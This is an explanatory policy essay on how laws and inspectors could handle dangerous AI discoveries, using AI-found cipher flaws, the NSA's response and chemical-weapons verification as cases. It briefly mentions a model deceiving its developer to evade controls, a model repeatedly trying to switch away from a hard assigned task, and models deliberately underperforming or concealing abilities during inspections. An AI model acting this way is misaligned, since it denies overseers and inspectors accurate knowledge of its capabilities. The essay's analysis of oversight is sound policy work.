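| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
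| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Serious incidents, including major security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

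Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can take over a well-defended company network. Nobody has used the model in an attack, and its weights are secure. Under all four sets of rules, the developer has no incident to report.

Officials might still hear about it eventually. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California a summary of any catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Companies that sign the EU's code report a model's risks to the European Commission's AI Office around the time of its release. The Act's two-week notice comes earlier, but it depends on computing power, so the Commission learns only that a powerful model exists, not whether it can hack.

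California's rule on deception comes closest to covering a discovery that has caused no harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. But the rule excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out, and a careful laboratory would hope to find it through such tests.

These laws fit hazardous findings even less well. If a company's model finds a flaw in a cipher that banks use, the flaw is not an incident, and it is hard to describe as a risk from the company's use of the model. When Anthropic and OpenAI found such flaws in 2026, they had to decide largely for themselves what to do.

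### HAWK and AES

The case began when Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES, neither of which endangered anyone. Anthropic described the attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026).

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to be secure even against quantum computers, which could break many of today's ciphers if anyone builds one large enough. HAWK was a candidate in a public contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but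 HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

AES encryption protects a large share of the world's data. The version that Anthropic studied scrambles each message in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full version's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, because the attacker would have to get the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

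Anthropic had asked the model to look for attacks, so neither discovery was accidental in the way that tabun's was. For AES, it had to ask repeatedly, because the model kept reporting that the cipher was too hard and trying to switch to an easier target. But the aim was harmless, and the company could not have known what the model would find.

Disclosing the HAWK attack was simple. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list on the day it published. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack did almost no harm. NIST holds public contests to catch such problems early, and an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

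Others with a similar model could develop attacks like these, because each cost only about $100,000 to develop and the people supervising the model were not experts in the relevant cryptography. This matters for any reporting rule, as does the time needed to check a result. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly another month to become confident that it was correct. If a reporting deadline started only when a laboratory was certain, the laboratory could withhold a dangerous result for weeks.

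Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate impact on real systems. It hoped that universities, companies and governments would work out an answer together.

### The weaknesses nobody has published

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so no software repair will remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have not named the affected ciphers and are keeping their methods and exact timelines secret.

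*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that protects the government's communications and spies on other countries'. The companies had not cracked encryption, VandeHei reports, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

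The public heard about the unpublished flaws in a confusing order. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published research on a different problem, a theoretical attack on two of NIST's new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The companies explained on Saturday that the NSA had meant the unpublished flaws, which do not affect the new standards. Readers could easily have thought it meant Monday's research, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the two, even though it would have been strange for the NSA to recommend the new standards in response to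 research that had weakened them.

On the day of its warning, the NSA also joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Meanwhile Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, posted that he had been briefed privately and that the problem was "a big deal". He said people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that secure most web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer without access to the findings, guessed from the wording of the official advice that common elliptic curves were much weaker than people had thought and that RSA might be safe for now. Bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value. By the weekend a US official was telling reporters that "the world is not ending".

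### Did the NSA ask the laboratories to stop?

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times had reported a similar request, under which a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the agency was considering going further by requiring researchers to hold US security clearances, limiting the ability of commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption, and demanding a first look at new discoveries.

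Wheatley gives conflicting dates for the pause, writing that Anthropic stopped in October and that Google and OpenAI followed in November, at the NSA's request, but also that the order to halt came in the days just before the 2 December warning. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Several news organisations had described a request by then, so the agency probably asked for something, perhaps more informally or narrowly than the reports suggested. The NSA could have asked three companies to stop attacking ciphers and still believed it was not slowing AI.

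### The case for keeping quiet

Secrecy has advantages while a weak cipher is still in use, because a published attack would help criminals at once but replacing the cipher takes years. The federal government's deadline for finishing its move to post-quantum cryptography is 2030, even after an executive order brought it forward from 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI, which understand the danger better than almost anyone, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems.

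Moving to a new cipher also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Each year that the method stays secret, some of those old messages lose their value.

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work from the companies. That risk is a good reason to limit how many people have the details, and perhaps to delay turning a weakness into a working attack. Even a general warning reveals that there is something to find.

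Other laboratories may find the same flaws without stealing anything. The best evidence is that two companies had already found weaknesses separately within a few months. This doesn't prove that a Chinese laboratory would succeed as quickly, because the two companies have similar models, hire from the same small pool of people, and have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. But Wheatley cites some experts' estimate that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If so, a rival that looked in the right place could find the flaws before most organisations had replaced their ciphers.

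Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made a related argument in *Fortune* that week. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, adding that people come to trust ciphers that survive repeated attempts to break them.

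Goldwasser is right about the field as a whole. If honest researchers stop, defenders learn less about which ciphers to trust, while everyone else carries on. Her argument is weaker against a short pause in work on one attack. Once a laboratory knows that a widely used cipher is vulnerable and has warned the people who need to replace it, making the attack faster does little more to protect them and gives thieves a better attack to steal. A few months' delay could be worthwhile even if a rival eventually catches up.

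The reported plan for security clearances would be much harder to defend. Leading AI companies employ researchers from around the world, and experts told Reuters that the rule could shut foreign staff out of work they had written themselves. It would not apply to laboratories abroad. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies also object, arguing that such controls would harm national security. The companies have a commercial interest in making this argument, but they may still be right.

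### How much did defenders need to know?

In this case the government could tell people how to protect themselves without revealing the unpublished flaws. The remedy is to move to post-quantum ciphers, and NIST had already published standards for those because of the threat from quantum computers. This was lucky, because if a model found a serious flaw in a cipher with no replacement, a warning would cause alarm without telling anyone what to do.

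Even here, the lack of detail made the advice less useful. A hospital with a hundred old systems cannot replace them all by spring, so it needs to know which to start with. If Valsorda's guess is right, the hospital should replace elliptic curves first and could use RSA as a stopgap, but officials have not confirmed this. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that arose in the absence of detail, including rumours that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

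The government could probably have named the affected family of ciphers without making an attack much easier, since Prince had already publicly told people to assume it was RSA or elliptic curves. His post gives an attacker nearly as much of a hint as an official announcement would, but a cautious hospital administrator may well wait for the announcement.

Private briefings also create a risk that people briefed early could trade on what they know. Cloudflare knew about the problem before its customers did, and news of it moved the prices of cryptocurrencies and security companies' shares. Nobody has alleged that anyone traded on the information, but a coordinator should keep a record of who knew what and when.

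### A secret regulatory regime

VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and it is not clear why officials keep this quiet. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but seems to approve of it, calling the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

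His view has some merit. The NSA knows more about breaking codes than any other part of the government, and it apparently persuaded rival companies to cooperate within months, without waiting for Congress. A new civilian office with 15 staff might have struggled to understand the findings.

But the government can keep a method of attack secret and still publish the rules on who must report such findings, how quickly, who decides what to release and how a company can appeal. A small developer outside the private talks can't follow a rule it has never heard of, and Congress can't judge whether officials had good reasons to reject a model if it doesn't know they rejected it.

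The NSA also has mixed motives. A weakness in a cipher that other governments use is valuable to a spy agency until someone fixes it. Soghoian worried about never knowing whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. Chemical companies had the same problem with Britain's Ministry of Supply in the 1950s.

In December the NSA told people to stop relying on the weak ciphers. This counts in its favour, because an agency that mainly wanted to exploit them would not have done so. VandeHei adds that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. But nobody outside the government can tell how long the NSA had known the ciphers were weak, because the companies have agreed not to publish the dates.

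### Why a laboratory might say nothing

The 2024 researchers collected many reasons not to report. A company may worry that officials will leak its trade secrets or that the news will damage its reputation. It may hesitate to warn rivals, because competition law restricts what companies can tell one another. A finder can also get into legal trouble, for example if a model produces information that the government has classified, or if the only way to confirm a result is to make an illegal substance. Independent researchers often don't know whom to tell, and some post their results online instead.

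The encryption case adds another reason. If the reports are accurate, the companies told the government promptly, and the government then asked them to stop work. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's researchers were privately extremely frustrated and worried that Chinese laboratories would catch up. Next time, a company in that position might finish the research before telling the government, or not look for such flaws at all.

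Employees also face risks. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

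Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company is entitled to stop employees from sharing its secrets, and a rule that excused every leak to an evaluator would make companies reluctant to give evaluators access. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee with an alarming test result could reasonably wonder whether calling METR would get them fired.

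California's SB 53 would offer such a person only limited help. It protects employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Independent evaluators are not on that list, though they may be the outsiders best able to understand the problem. The simplest remedy would be to add approved evaluators, on condition that they keep the information secure. It is also unclear whether a newly discovered capability would count as a specific danger before anyone had misused it.

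### A duty that starts with the discovery

A better law would require a laboratory to report when it has good reason to believe that it has found a listed capability, or a flaw that would endanger a system in wide use, even if no harm has occurred and the finding is not yet proven. The first report could be a few lines long and due within 72 hours, which is New York's deadline for incidents. A fuller account could follow once staff have checked the result. Some early reports would be wrong, and the law should not penalise honest false alarms.

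The laboratory would also have to secure what it had found. This means restricting access to a model with a dangerous capability and protecting its weights or, if the discovery is a method, limiting copies and keeping a list of everyone who has seen it. The laboratory could continue research needed to confirm the danger and help defenders, but it might have to ask before building a more powerful attack. Automatically halting the whole field would punish the companies that report.

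Reports should go to a civilian coordinator whose job is defence. The coordinator could consult the NSA when it needed advice on codebreaking, but the law should forbid any agency that receives a report from using it to attack anyone. If governments refuse, the law could at least set a deadline for officials to warn the people at risk, and require someone outside the spy agency to approve any delay.

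The deadline for publication would have to vary. A flaw in a program with one maker may take a few months to fix, while a cipher built into payment cards and old medical equipment may take years to replace. HAWK needed no delay except to notify its designers as a courtesy. In each case the coordinator should release the protective advice first, then the names of the affected systems, and the method of attack only when few people still depend on those systems.

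The scheme also needs to include foreign governments, because their citizens use the same ciphers. British officials confirmed an undisclosed problem in December, so the Americans had evidently told at least one ally. A country that learns of such a flaw from the news has less time to prepare and more reason to suspect that someone has been reading its encrypted messages.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have acted much the same under this law, since they reported quickly, restricted access and supported a public warning. The government would have had to change more, by publishing its rules, explaining any request to stop work and telling a hospital which of its hundred systems to replace first.

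## Could anyone check that such rules were kept?

A laboratory could break a reporting law by keeping quiet, so outsiders would need a way to find out. The OPCW has checked on governments and chemical companies since 1997. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every chemical weapon members declared, but they spent more than a decade looking for weapons Syria had hidden.

### Routine inspections

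Members declared 72,304 tons of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of them by July 2023, when the United States finished last. Fourteen states also declared 97 weapons factories, of which they demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. These figures come from *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a background paper the OPCW wrote for a UN conference in 2025.

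Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that exceed the treaty's thresholds. By the end of August 2025 they had made 4,891 of these visits in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year. Members approved 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The 2027 figure restores the usual number from before the pandemic, according to India (2025). *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the workforce at only about 100 international civil servants.

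Routine visits test whether a state's declarations are accurate. They reveal little about a plant that the state never declared.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand one in any other member's territory at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members, so the accused state could not block it with the support of just a few allies.

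No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. No member has asked for a formal investigation of an alleged attack under the treaty either, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for improvised missions, which have gone to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine.

A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal secret intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments tend not to request one when a great power backs the violator. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after the attack on Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. Russia would have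 struggled to find the 31 votes needed to block it. But the inspectors would still have needed to know where to look, and they later had more than 100 suspect sites to choose from.

Some members have not made even basic preparations for an inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the team could use. Inspectors could also serve for only seven years, so the organisation kept losing experienced staff until members agreed to let it rehire some of them.

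Even a successful inspection would end in a political decision. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that inspectors establish the facts and the Executive Council then decides, by a two-thirds majority, how to respond. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years, adds that the convention is vague about who makes the final decision on whether a state broke the rules. He thinks the system handled less serious lapses well until the attacks in Syria and Salisbury polarised the members.

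### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 weapons factories that Syria had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). His forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018.

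The inspectors did not believe Syria's declaration. From 2014 onwards they listed 26 problems with it, and 19 were still unresolved in May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They could tell that something was missing but could not find it while the government that had hidden it was in power.

Assad fell in December 2024. Seventeen months later, with the new government's help, an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. By then the Syrian authorities had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

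The OPCW's search in Syria is far from over. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May it had visited just over 20 locations. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities had reported them to the OPCW. Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

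Russia's delegate told the UN Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was too quick to assign blame, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). That complaint is hard to believe when Syria itself agrees with the inspectors. Still, for twelve years the OPCW could do no more than keep the case open.

### Tear gas in the trenches

In Ukraine, by contrast, the inspectors have had plenty of evidence. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a front-line trench. It confirmed CS in further samples in 2025. The ban on tear gas applies to warfare and not to policing, so the grenade's location matters more than its contents. However, Ukraine had asked for technical help, and under that arrangement the OPCW did not try to establish who had used the gas.

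The reported incidents are also far too many for a small inspectorate to investigate. Nearly 14,000 have been reported since the 2022 invasion, according to a letter from chemical weapons experts reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). The United States and several European governments accuse Russian forces of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

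The OPCW is running out of money. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). According to the experts' letter, the United States owed $17 million. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the work of destroying the weapons found in Syria might have to stop too. The United States, as the largest funder, may halt much of the inspectorate's work just by paying late, even though Russia could not have closed it down by voting against it.

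### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the natural comparison, because it has a purpose test but no schedules and no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they provide for checks. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The highest score was 58.69, for START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

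The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the biological treaty's official papers, and it secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Outsiders learned much of the truth only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

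This is strong evidence that a ban on purposes will not restrain a government that has decided to cheat and expects nobody to check. Civilian research also gave the programme good cover.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence that inspectors would have stopped the programme. British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. They saw equipment that alarmed them, and their hosts denied everything. We also can't tell from the Soviet case how many other governments the ban dissuaded, since a weapons programme that never started leaves no evidence. The purpose test still helped in one way, because once the facts were out, nobody could argue that the weapons had been legal.

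Members of the biological weapons treaty spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same objections.

### Lessons from other treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues searched a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Sweden, for a better way to check that AI rules are kept. The database covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

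In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for two-country treaties. The researchers think this gives an AI treaty a strong precedent for having its own inspectorate. The precedent is weaker than that, since even the larger treaties use such inspectors less than half the time, but the reasoning is sound. Nearly 200 countries could not easily organise inspections of one another, and a country that cheated would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

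They also found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. They therefore propose three layers of checking for AI:

1. A global network would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit sites when the network found something odd or a government asked, and would visit the most important sites routinely.
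3. An unexplained surge in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make the accusation.

The third layer is a sensible response to the OPCW's experience. It would need careful tuning, because a popular product launch also causes a surge. It would also only help inspectors gain access, and inspectors in Syria had plenty of access to the country but still could not find the rockets.

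The researchers name three ways in which controlling AI differs from earlier arms control. First, dual use is a harder problem. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of detecting a substance. Chemical inspectors have some experience with dual use because chlorine has civilian uses, but that experience is not encouraging.

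Second, the people who could do the job can earn far more elsewhere. The researchers put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say that senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-3)* offered about $8,700 a month in early 2026, which is within the range for inspectors. Third, the Convention's inspection rules from 1997 largely still work, but rules for inspecting AI would have to keep up with capabilities that change every 6 to 24 months.

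Wan and colleagues, working at the same event, were more cautious about what AI inspectors could achieve. They found that treaty verification works best when inspectors get deep access and inspections start automatically. But they expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be hard to arrange and justify, so they think reporting duties and automatic triggers are more realistic. They also found that political conditions explained the strongest treaties better than the danger of the weapons did. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to check on the other and had similar means to do it.

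*Governing dual-use technologies* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) draws on case studies of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements. It recommends that an AI agreement have reliable ways to detect violations, real consequences for them, and rules that can adapt quickly. The agreement should also protect countries' secrets during inspections and give countries a reason to join. The OPCW's record suggests adding secure funding to that list.

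### What an inspector could see

AI inspectors would have several physical and written traces to examine:

| Evidence | How to check it | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records, counts at data centres | What the chips are computing |
| Electricity | Grid data, satellite images of cooling equipment | Whether a site is training a model or serving customers |
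| Training runs | Computer logs, interviews with staff | Runs missing from the logs, and what the model learned |
| Evaluation results | Reading the records and repeating the tests | Tests nobody ran, and abilities the model concealed |

Large training runs are hard to hide. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need almost 8,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 such chips. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site would use about 40 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. A government could spot such a site from electricity records alone.

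In another 2024 paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some, such as satellite images and tips from insiders, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require it to admit inspectors, or depend on special features in the chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how many calculations they could perform, and would need licences to keep working. Officials would track chips and their users through the supply chain, and governments would cap production and control exports.

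Such a regime could work only if the chips were tamper-proof and every major producer took part. It is also a poor fit for unplanned capabilities, because a developer could have a licence for its training run, stay within every limit and still end up with a model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. Monitoring would at least give inspectors a list of the places where this might happen, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Inspectors have never had such a list for nerve agents, which any pesticide laboratory might discover by accident.

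That advantage may not last, because training methods keep improving and a smaller run may one day produce the same capability.

### What would stay hidden

The discovery itself might leave almost no trace. Suppose an engineer runs a test and sees a model write a working attack on a power station. If the engineer doesn't save the result, inspectors won't be able to detect it from chip counts or electricity bills. Even if a record exists, they may not find it. Anthropic missed one of its own four hacking incidents when it first searched its records, although it was trying to find them all. Outside inspectors would know the records less well, and the staff they dealt with might want them to fail.

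A copied model is just as hard to find. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the file a developer showed them and check later that it had not changed, but they could not learn from this whether another copy existed. They might not detect the copy when it was run either, because a single attack needs so little computing that nobody could pick it out of a data centre's electricity use.

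A hazardous finding is even harder to trace, because someone who understands a flaw in a cipher can remember it and doesn't need a drive to take it out of the building.

Repeating a developer's tests would be the closest equivalent to taking a chemical sample. The OPCW sends samples to independent laboratories, and an AI inspectorate could likewise ask two teams to test the same model separately. This would catch a developer that had reported false scores. It would work less well if the model deliberately underperformed, or if the developer handed over a weaker version than its own staff used. To rule out such a swap, inspectors would need to watch the model running on the company's own computers, and Wan and colleagues expect companies and governments to resist such deep access.

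So AI inspectors would probably be in the same position as the OPCW in Syria. They could check what a developer declared and might notice inconsistencies, but they would struggle to find what it had left out.

### Who could send an inspector?

The OPCW has no authority to inspect AI companies. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations or consult the OPCW before releasing a new version. Anthropic and OpenAI have both advertised for chemical weapons specialists, who will do something like the work of international inspectors but answer only to their employers. Sofi wants a law requiring companies to submit their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

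The OPCW has no direct power over chemical companies or AI companies. National laws require pesticide factories to declare their chemicals and admit inspectors, and governments could pass similar laws for AI companies. The OPCW would be a good judge of whether a model's advice on nerve agents was dangerous, but it has no special knowledge of hacking or ciphers, and it can barely afford its present work.

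Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, under a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will be the first compulsory outside checks in the United States.

Auditors who could read internal test records would have a good chance of catching a company that recorded an alarming result and hid it, but they would be less likely to catch one that never ran the test. The industry also moves fast enough that a developer could release a dangerous model and replace it between yearly audits. An Illinois audit does nothing about a laboratory in a country that has no such law.

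Interviewing staff may be the most useful thing an auditor could do. The world learned about the Novichoks from Vil Mirzayanov and about Biopreparat from Vladimir Pasechnik, both scientists who had worked on the programmes. An engineer who has seen a worrying test result is in a similar position, but has no need to defect if an auditor on site has a legal right to ask about it. Auditors should be able to interview staff in private, and the law should bar employers from firing people for answering truthfully.
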